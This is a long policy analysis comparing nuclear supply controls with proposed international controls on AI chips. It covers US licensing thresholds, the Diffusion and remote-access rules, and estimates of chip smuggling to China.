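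Pakistan obtained the technology to enrich uranium despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 guidelines. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took home lists of suppliers and designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms, often legally, because the guidelines covered specialised nuclear equipment but not ordinary industrial goods.

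From the late 1980s Khan's network sold the technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. By then it could get parts made outside the main supplier states, including at a factory in Malaysia, which was not an NSG member. The network collapsed after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003.

Khan's career shows two weaknesses of export controls. They could not recall designs that had already left the Netherlands, and they did little to restrain a buyer that had become a seller. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) concludes that traditional controls mostly do not affect such secondary suppliers, though in some cases they may slow these suppliers or raise their costs. A chip design would be less useful to a thief than a centrifuge design, because the thief would also need a fab capable of making the chip. But under an allied agreement, China could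 become a secondary supplier of its own chips.

The group has also made exceptions for political reasons. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, its members exempted India from the requirement that buyers place all their nuclear activity under safeguards. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could now import reactors and fuel on easier terms than any other state outside the treaty. It offered a large market, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. Chip suppliers could be tempted to make similar exceptions for a rich or strategically useful state outside the agreement, and each exemption would give other outsiders less reason to join.

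India then applied to join the group, as did Pakistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the group has refused both bids because neither country is a party to the NPT. China has been the most prominent opponent of India's bid. The 2008 exemption already allows India to import nuclear material for its power industry, although India argues that it needs membership to do so. Membership would mainly give India status and a say in decisions that require consensus, including whether to admit Pakistan.

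Pakistan received no exemption but continued to import reactors from China. China joined the NSG in 2004 and later built two more reactors at Chashma, both running by 2017. It argued that a cooperation agreement from before it joined covered them, which the United States disputed. The NSG's guidelines exempt agreements made before a supplier joined but don't say how much new construction such an agreement can cover. A chip agreement with a similar clause would need to limit the exemption by quantity and date. Otherwise a supplier could sign a loosely worded contract just before joining and deliver chips under it for years.

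### Evidence that controls slow proliferation

The best-known case against relying on supply controls is *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014). Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development and what it takes to build a centrifuge, drawing on formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News that the study covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

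Kemp concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could now assemble. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help.

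Kemp argues that states became more capable while the requirements for making weapons material stayed the same. A centrifuge that could make weapons material in 1965 can still do so, but the tools needed to build one have gone from state of the art to commonplace, a change he dates to the 1970s and 1980s. On this account, supply control can buy time but eventually fails against any state with reasonable engineering skills. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the security threats and desire for status that lead governments to want nuclear weapons.

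Older American documents suggest that export controls could once have delayed centrifuge programs for longer. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to papers published by the National Security Archive (2015). An early estimate in another National Security Archive collection was that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years to build a centrifuge plant and would still depend on help from a more advanced country. If that estimate and Kemp's dating are both right, suppliers had about 20 to 30 years when they could have stopped such a state by refusing to sell.

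Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. He accepts that they restrict the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to nuclear weapons, and that they can add to the difficulties of states with weak institutions. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme.

Other specialists doubt that determined states can usually develop nuclear weapons without outside help. Introducing a discussion of nuclear supply, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) stated that governments seeking weapons rarely develop programmes by themselves and that other states, firms and illicit networks help them. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, names Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as states that lacked the ability to make centrifuges and relied on foreign purchases.

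The two sides disagree partly because they look at different countries. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and never built a bomb. The opposing cases are poorer or more isolated states that wanted one. Sweden's ability to build a centrifuge is weak evidence that Libya could. But a state that bought from abroad may have had an alternative, because a government in a hurry will buy what it could make more slowly. The record of such purchases therefore probably overstates how much these states depended on imports, and Kemp's count probably understates how hard independent development would be for the states that suppliers worry about.

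Gheorghe offers the most systematic evidence that supply control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Using sources in eight languages, including documents from 20 archives, she identified who supplied every research reactor, power reactor, and enrichment or reprocessing plant in the world between 1939 and 2014. She compared the number of suppliers and sales with the number of nuclear-armed states in three periods. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when sales were largely unrestricted, and two did between 1975 and 1990, after the NSG began. After 1990, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up. In the late 1970s, about a dozen states were still seeking weapons or the means to make them quickly, and Gheorghe thinks many of them would have succeeded without the NSG.

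The timing fits her argument but does not prove it. The NPT took effect only four years before India's test, and American security guarantees and threats of sanctions also discouraged several governments. There have been only ten nuclear-armed states, so a different outcome in two or three countries would change the pattern. Pakistan and North Korea also got some of what they needed from smugglers, and her figures cover only official sales.

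Gheorghe and Kemp also measure different things. She looks at sales of complete plants, and he looks at whether a state could manage without buying one. A closed market for plants may have stopped states with weak industries and delayed others, even if a capable state could always build its own.

Gheorghe attributes the NSG's success to great powers, which she argues are the only states that can stop competing suppliers from relaxing their conditions to win contracts. They do this best when one power dominates or when two have a mild rivalry. Washington and Moscow could create the NSG because their relations had improved by 1975, whereas in the 1950s each had courted India for fear of losing it to the other. A joint agreement on chips would meet her condition if Washington and Beijing could keep their rivalry mild. An allied agreement would leave both powers with reasons to win over third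 countries by selling them chips.

### Chips and nuclear goods compared

Chip suppliers would be better placed than nuclear suppliers in some respects and worse placed in others.

| | Nuclear goods | AI chips | Effect on chip control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 6 to 59 for each dual-use item | 1 to 3 at many steps | Strengthens it |
| Civilian market | Few plants; the most dangerous kinds are separate from reactors | Very large; the same chip has permitted and prohibited uses | Weakens it |
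| Ageing | Plants last for decades and fissile material far longer | Typical life of three to six years | Strengthens it at the frontier |
| Detection | Small centrifuge plants are hard to find, but enrichment leaves traces | Large data centres are easy to find, small clusters are not | Depends on the size of run to be stopped |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA | None | Weakens it |
| Norm | Nearly all states have accepted a treaty against the spread of weapons | No comparable treaty | Weakens it |

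Belfield takes his range for nuclear goods from Doyle (2019). His comparison slightly overstates the gap between nuclear goods and chips, because it sets the ordinary industrial goods on the NSG's dual-use list against the most concentrated steps of chipmaking. Complete enrichment plants, which also have few makers, would be a fairer comparison for EUV machines. The gap is still large enough to matter. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers, approaching four at a time, can arrange 210 different contests between them. With three suppliers approached two at a time, there are only three possible contests. With a single supplier, there are none. She says this has hardly ever happened in the nuclear market, but every buyer of EUV machines faces it.

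Nuclear suppliers can sell civilian buyers most of what they want without selling them the means to make bomb material. A power reactor alone does not produce usable bomb material, so the NSG can allow reactor sales under safeguards while blocking nearly all sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers get electricity in return for accepting these limits. Civilian and prohibited uses are harder to separate with AI chips, because a cluster that serves a bank's customers one week can train a prohibited model the next. Selling less trusted buyers chips with slower connections between them, as Belfield suggests, would partly separate the two uses.

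Chips are also far more numerous than nuclear facilities. Gheorghe's data cover 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. That makes 1,699 facilities over 75 years, or about 23 a year, each at a fixed site. A single large data centre contains tens of thousands of chips, and its owner could ship any of them elsewhere. A licensing office would have to handle most chip sales by general rules because it could not study each one in detail, as it can with reactor sales.

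Chips age quickly, which helps suppliers by undermining the process that Kemp describes. A state that catches up with the chips of five years ago still can't match the current frontier. This helps much more if the agreement aims to keep outsiders from the largest training runs than if it sets a fixed ceiling, such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a fixed ceiling, the requirement stays the same, as it did for centrifuges. On the assumptions used earlier, 32 H100s could reach that total in a year, and so could 320 chips with a tenth of their performance. More efficient training would reduce both numbers. Supply control would then have to keep a state from making a few hundred mediocre chips, and making them gets easier every year.

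Detection also depends on the size of the run. Large data centres are much easier to find than a small centrifuge plant, which Jenkins notes is unlikely to be detected remotely, but a hundred H100s fit into 13 ordinary AI servers. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can wipe surfaces for uranium particles and learn from them how highly the plant has enriched uranium, even after the work has stopped. A chip carries no such trace of the models it has trained, so data centre inspectors would need logs or continuous monitoring.

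The most serious practical difference is probably that AI has no inspectorate. The NSG could make full safeguards a condition of supply in 1992 because the IAEA already had inspectors, standard agreements and decades of practice. Belfield points out that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree on its model inspection agreement. That is two to four times the working life of an AI chip. Until an AI agency could certify buyers, suppliers would have to rely on their own export officials and on buyers' promises. They could still refuse a sale, but would find it hard to tell whether a buyer met the conditions for one.

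Most customers of nuclear suppliers also share the suppliers' norm against the spread of nuclear weapons. Jenkins counted only five states outside the NPT in 2014: India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. He attributes the treaty's success mainly to its members' belief that it makes them safer, and suspects that fear of attack also deterred some of them from seeking the bomb. A customer that does not want its neighbours to have the bomb has reason to accept controls on itself. Governments share no such norm about powerful AI, and many are spending heavily to obtain it. Hendrycks and colleagues think all states have an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states, but they expect access to chips to define national power. A norm against arming terrorists would not give a government reason to accept limits on its own chips.

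Several states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Kemp observes that most countries with centrifuges were content to have the ability to build weapons without using it. A state with enough chips to train a powerful model has commercial reasons to train one, while a state with centrifuges has no comparable reason to use them for weapons. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on denying supply than the nuclear regime does.

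Chip suppliers are well placed to copy the NSG's refusals to sell, at least while production stays concentrated. They would find it harder to copy its conditional sales, which require a way to check buyers and a reason for buyers to accept the terms.

### The charge that suppliers form a cartel

States subject to nuclear controls have long complained that the controls divide the world into haves and have-nots. The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states, and every other state that joins must forgo nuclear weapons. India refused IAEA safeguards because it saw them as a way for the haves to keep the have-nots down. Supply controls add a commercial grievance, because the states that set the conditions also profit from the sales.

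The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exporters, has had the same trouble. Governments later created a code of conduct with lighter commitments that more states could join. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) finds that critics still saw the code as an instrument of the haves, and calls this perception a "birth defect" of both arrangements. Wider membership alone may therefore not remove the resentment. The paper recommends giving participants more practical benefits and relying less on diplomatic commitments.

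The NSG's defenders reply that its controls make trade possible, because a supplier can sell a reactor more freely if it trusts the buyer not to use it for a bomb. Under the guidelines, suppliers should help buyers obtain nuclear material for peaceful uses, and the special rules for enrichment may not take away the rights of states that meet the criteria. The group has also admitted Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Mexico and South Africa, so its members are no longer only the richest countries. And a state without nuclear weapons may gain more from its neighbours' restraint than it loses by its own. These arguments are strongest for a country that wants electricity and has no plans for a bomb, but they do less to answer the complaint that five states keep weapons which the rest must renounce.

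Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to meet the same criticism, and replies that, unlike the 2024 export controls, it would offer countries a way to regain access to chips. That is a fair reply in China's case, but it would not satisfy a country that can buy chips freely today and would lose that right unless it accepted new inspections.

The charge would apply differently to each AI proposal. Under Belfield's plan, members could keep training the largest models while excluding other states from doing so. MIRI's ban on large training runs would also bind the United States and China, which removes that inequality but leaves both with a veto no other state has. Under either plan, exclusion would probably harm a country more than exclusion from nuclear trade. A country refused a reactor can generate electricity from gas or sunlight, but one refused AI chips would have to rent computing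 from abroad or go without much of modern AI.

American firms lead in both chips and AI services, so a refused buyer could suspect that a safety rule was protecting those firms' market. Suppliers could address this suspicion by publishing the criteria for refusal, letting an outside body review decisions, and selling promptly to states that qualify. The NSG's exemption for India would be a poor precedent because it rewarded India's strategic value more than its compliance.

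## Licensing exports of AI chips and remote access to them

The United States already licenses exports of AI chips, and supplier states could adapt its rules to withhold chips from non-party states. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers these rules. Since November 2026 they have also covered foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

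### Which chips need a licence

Exporters first have to know which products the rules cover. The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

The factor of two is there because each multiply-accumulate consists of a multiplication and an addition. Many chips work twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so multiplying by the bit length gives them the same score at both. If a chip's scores at different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

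An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure.

The first rule, in 2022, tested both a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China that kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that in October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density. Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Testing it stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling a powerful chip as several small ones.

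The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) puts data-centre chips in two classes. The stricter class covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The other class covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An H100 has 814 square millimetres of logic, so its density is 19.4. Its TPP and density are more than three times the stricter class's thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92.

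Nvidia designed the H20 for China after these limits appeared. It performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 (the 148 already counts multiplications and additions separately). Its die area is the same as the H100's, so its density is 2.9. The H20 needed no licence because its TPP was just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2.

The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100's 3,350, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Its January 2026 policy on sales of H200-class chips to China limits both arithmetic and memory speed. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, gives the ceilings as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chip designers could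 also design chips to fall just under the thresholds of an agreement among several governments, which would probably revise them more slowly than a single agency can.

### Destinations, licences and penalties

The 2023 rule extended licensing to 43 countries, partly to stop companies from passing chips on to China. It also applies to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea (other law firms count 22). Members of an AI agreement could apply the same licensing procedure to a list of non-party states.

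Such a control can easily become unclear, as the rule on subsidiaries shows. After Washington announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw a later rule, exporters were unsure whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still needed a licence. The bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips these subsidiaries received in the meantime, and that the guidance let data centres keep using them.

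An exporter that needs a licence applies to the bureau, which judges the application under a stated policy, such as a presumption of denial. The bureau can also attach conditions. The January 2026 policy caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

Exporters must also check what the buyer will do with the chips. Even where exports to a destination need no licence, an exporter can't go ahead if it knows the chips will be put to a prohibited use. American export law counts awareness of a high probability of such use as knowledge, so an exporter that ignores an obvious warning sign is also liable.

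Violations can lead to imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. For a foreign company, the most serious threat is often losing access to American goods. The bureau can put the company on its Entity List, so that others need a licence to supply it.

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

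An Nvidia chip can go from TSMC's fab to a Taiwanese server factory and then to a customer in Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule still makes it subject to American licensing.

The rule has two tests. The chip must meet the technical definition of a controlled AI chip, and either the chip or the major equipment in the plant that made it must be the direct product of certain American technology or software. TSMC's customers design chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence, and its plants use machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. An advanced AI chip from Taiwan therefore passes both tests, even if a non-American company designed it.

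In January 2025 the bureau extended the rule for AI chips to every destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the bureau kept that scope in November 2026. A controlled chip stays controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

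American officials can't search a fab in Taiwan without the Taiwanese government's consent. The rule works because TSMC would lose far more by losing access to American machines and software than by refusing a customer. The same threat has little force against a company that is already cut off. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning may deter a bank in Singapore from buying the chips, but it gives Huawei little reason to stop making them.

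If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands joined an agreement, they could license exports under their own laws. The American rule would then be useful mainly as a backstop, for example if one of them enforced its controls weakly. It would also cause resentment, because one member would be claiming authority over goods made in other member countries.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped how many chips others could get. It is the closest a government has come to dividing the world as an AI agreement would, although the United States set the divisions alone and there was no agreement for other countries to join.

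The rule put countries into three groups:

1. The United States and 18 allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them, and they include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
2. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, faced a presumption of denial.
3. Most other countries could buy chips up to a national cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) names India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among them.

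The national cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing security assurances with Washington. Each buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders didn't count towards the cap.

Companies could get more chips if the bureau approved their security and business ties. An approved company based in a capped country could reach about 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027, or 320,000 H100s, more than six times the cap for the whole country. Approved companies based in the first group could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in that group and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. A company with a million controlled chips could place up to 70,000 in India and up to 250,000 across all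 the capped countries.

These larger allowances resemble the bargain Belfield proposes, since buyers got more chips in return for supervision. But the three groups mostly followed American alliances, though only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, and Poland, a NATO ally, was not. Capped countries had no published route into the first group. An agreement with clear conditions for entry would partly address these problems, but it would still leave some countries worse off than they are today.

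Chip companies argued that buyers subject to the caps would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the governments of American allies objected to second-class treatment. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed adds that the caps had started a race among importers, because each large order would reduce what was left for others in the same country.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The bureau objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. It told its officials not to enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether the caps would have worked. The withdrawal is better evidence that rationing chips to friendly countries is hard, though a change of government also contributed to it. Under a joint agreement, the companies' main argument would be much weaker, because China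 would be withholding its chips too.

### The rule of November 2026

A replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took 18 months. It came into force on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that the public could still comment after it took effect. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, not the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

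Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still get similar computing power in three ways. It could rent advanced chips in a foreign data centre, have someone divert them through a third country, or design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it. The rule tightens control over all three.

**Rented computing.** Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips these customers can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which have 72 chips each, the fifth rack takes the total over the limit.

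The count covers linked data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. As worded, however, the limit would still allow a Chinese company to rent several hundred H100s in each of multiple unconnected data centres.

A limit of this size would do far more to restrict frontier training than to enforce a low ceiling. On the assumptions used earlier, 758 H100s would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield would require notification. They would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, and could match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in under seven weeks. To stop a customer from reaching MIRI's ceiling within a year, the limit would have to be about 500,000 TPP, or 32 H100s.

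Sellers must obtain enough information about a data centre's customer checks to show that they don't know of a prohibited use. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't rent through a subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

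These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting more than the limit to such companies, the bureau treats the change as a transfer that needs its own licence, even if the operator did not import the chips. Data centres that were already renting above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau reviews applications case by case. It exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

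The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 758 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, while an American company would need a licence to rent out that many in Johor.

The rule adds licence requirements for five countries that the US government considers likely transit points for diverted chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt if suppliers send monthly reports on each sale, including the end user, the quantity and the TPP. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates that applies from July 2026.

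| Buyer or destination | Is a licence needed for advanced AI chips? | How the bureau decides |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries, Macau, and companies based there | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some weaker chips going to China or Macau |
| Other countries already on American control lists over security or missile concerns | Yes, with some exceptions for close partners | Presumption of approval |
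| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the sale involves only preapproved parties | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for companies based in the United States | Case by case |
| Any foreign data centre above the 12 million TPP limit | Yes | Case by case |

The bureau considers how good the five countries' own export controls are and how far they cooperate with American enforcement. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. This gives governments that have not agreed to police chips a reason to do so. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres would have to disclose imported chips and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

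**Foreign foundries.** In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced logic chips were controlled data-centre chips. They could overcome the presumption if the bureau trusted the designer, or if a fab or an approved packaging firm confirmed that the finished chip was too small to qualify. Such a rule is needed because a customer can misdescribe a design to a foundry, and the finished product may combine several dies.

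Under the November rule, designers based in the five newly licensed countries or in countries already on the control lists can no longer use the confirmation routes and generally need approved or authorised status instead. Another provision requires a licence for every destination of the finished chip if the designer has neither status. Holland & Knight point out that designers in Israel, a close American partner with a large chip-design industry, can't qualify for authorised status and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

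A similar rule would be very important under an AI agreement. Without it, a non-party state with good engineers but no fab could design its own AI chip and order it from TSMC under a false description, instead of trying to buy chips from Nvidia.

The bureau may not have the legal power to enforce all of the rule. In 2009 it advised that providing computing over a network was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bureau later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law is enough.

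The bureau also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and the bureau now says this always included cases where such a company used more than half of a data centre's computing. It advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster says the bureau's claims about past rentals are open to challenge. Courts have not yet settled either question, and governments planning an agreement could avoid both by explicitly covering remote access in their laws.

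### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

Reliable totals for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad are hard to find, because data centres rarely publish customer lists and the companies often rent through intermediaries. Trade figures are indirect evidence. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips after controls on China tightened, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. But these imports also serve local and American customers, and some of the chips may have been smuggled on to China, so the figures give only a rough upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented there.

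In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, in 32 racks, at a data centre in Jakarta. At 2.592 million TPP a rack, that is about 83 million TPP, or 5,200 H100-equivalents. One mid-sized customer was renting almost seven times the new limit. The case shows that such deals were practical, but it is weak evidence of their total scale, since reporters are more likely to notice large deals.

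Renting remote access to chips probably matters more for a small state outside the agreement than for China, because the small state may not have its own data centre that can house thousands of chips.

### Banning rentals or monitoring them

Renting undermines an export control because the customer can use a chip without owning it, but the host keeps control of the chip. A state that buys 10,000 chips can use them for years after its supplier cuts it off, while a state that rents them can lose access to them the same day. Katten advise data centres to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, and to track how much computing each group of customers uses. Hosts with those rights could enforce an agreement's limits much faster than a customs service.

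The choice is therefore between banning rentals to non-party states and allowing them under supervision, as MIRI's draft would at first.

Monitoring could start with billing records, since hosts usually charge by the chip-hour. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 cluster needs about 280,000 chip-hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 140,000 at full 8-bit speed. A customer that used fewer than 140,000 could not have exceeded the ceiling on those chips. If a customer used more, the host would have to find out whether the customer was training a model or serving users, perhaps by examining how the chips exchanged data or by asking for logs.

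A customer could still split its work among several hosts under different company names. To detect this, hosts would need to share records and identify the real owners, as the November rule already calls for within linked data centres. Hosts will be reluctant to reveal their customers to rivals or foreign governments, so an agreement would probably need a trusted body to combine the records.

The main weakness of monitored access is that cutting off a customer does not undo the work the customer has already done. A company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished model home and run it there with much less computing than training required. To prevent this, the host has to notice the training run before it finishes. Monthly reports like those the November rule requires from chip sellers would be too slow for a run of 15 days.

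A ban avoids this problem and is simpler to enforce, since a host only has to identify the customer. But the supplier can no longer see what the customer is doing, and the customer has more reason to smuggle chips or buy them from China. A ban would also affect hospitals and banks that have no interest in training large models. If it covered rentals to China, it would send Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have rented American chips.

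The November rule falls between the two, because small rentals remain legal and larger ones need a licence, which the bureau could grant on condition that the host monitors the customer. The January 2026 policy on sales to China is also meant to control remote use, but it relies on the buyer in China to do the screening. A host in a member state would be a better monitor, because inspectors could visit it and its government could punish it.

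Monitored rentals look like the better choice for most non-party states because they allow ordinary uses of AI and let suppliers cut off access. A ban is probably safer for a government that openly intends to exceed the agreement's training limit, since monitoring could fail by missing a single training run. Either policy requires the main hosts to be in member states. Under an allied agreement that excluded China, Chinese cloud companies could rent out Huawei chips to any state that the members had cut off.

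## Smuggling of AI chips

An export licence works only if the exporter knows where the chips are going and tells officials. Smugglers conceal the real buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s to China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The real number could be less than half or more than double that, because most of the evidence comes from indictments and press investigations.

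### How chips reach barred buyers

Most known cases began with a purchase that looked lawful. Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country and ships them on to China. The shell companies then disappear. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

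Front companies also operate inside the United States. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that in November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors allege that the group falsified contracts and shipping documents.

A buyer can also lie about how it will use the chips. It may claim to be building a data centre in a permitted country but never install the chips there. The seller often has to judge such a plan before the data centre exists.

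C4ADS, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from the US government, found sales and shipments of restricted chips in procurement and trade records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million through small regional suppliers between July 2025 and January 2026. Chips worth another $13.4 million passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These sums are much smaller than those in the criminal cases, partly because C4ADS counted only records that named the chip.

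Once the chips are in China, sellers face little legal risk, since Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under US export controls. In 2024, American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers there.

Large-scale smuggling of AI chips is recent. In written testimony to Congress, Allen, an AI policy analyst, found no public evidence of it before October 2023, when the United States tightened its export controls. By mid-2024, members of eight smuggling networks had shown journalists evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million each.

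### Estimates of the number of chips

Epoch AI estimates the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raises it for undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by an estimate of what each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimates are 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. These are reasonably close, but both calculations rely on some of the same cases.

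Estimates of total chip smuggling depend most on the share that is detected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10 and 80 percent of it, with a median of about 25 percent. That median implies three undetected chips for every one found, and the 10 percent figure implies nine. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

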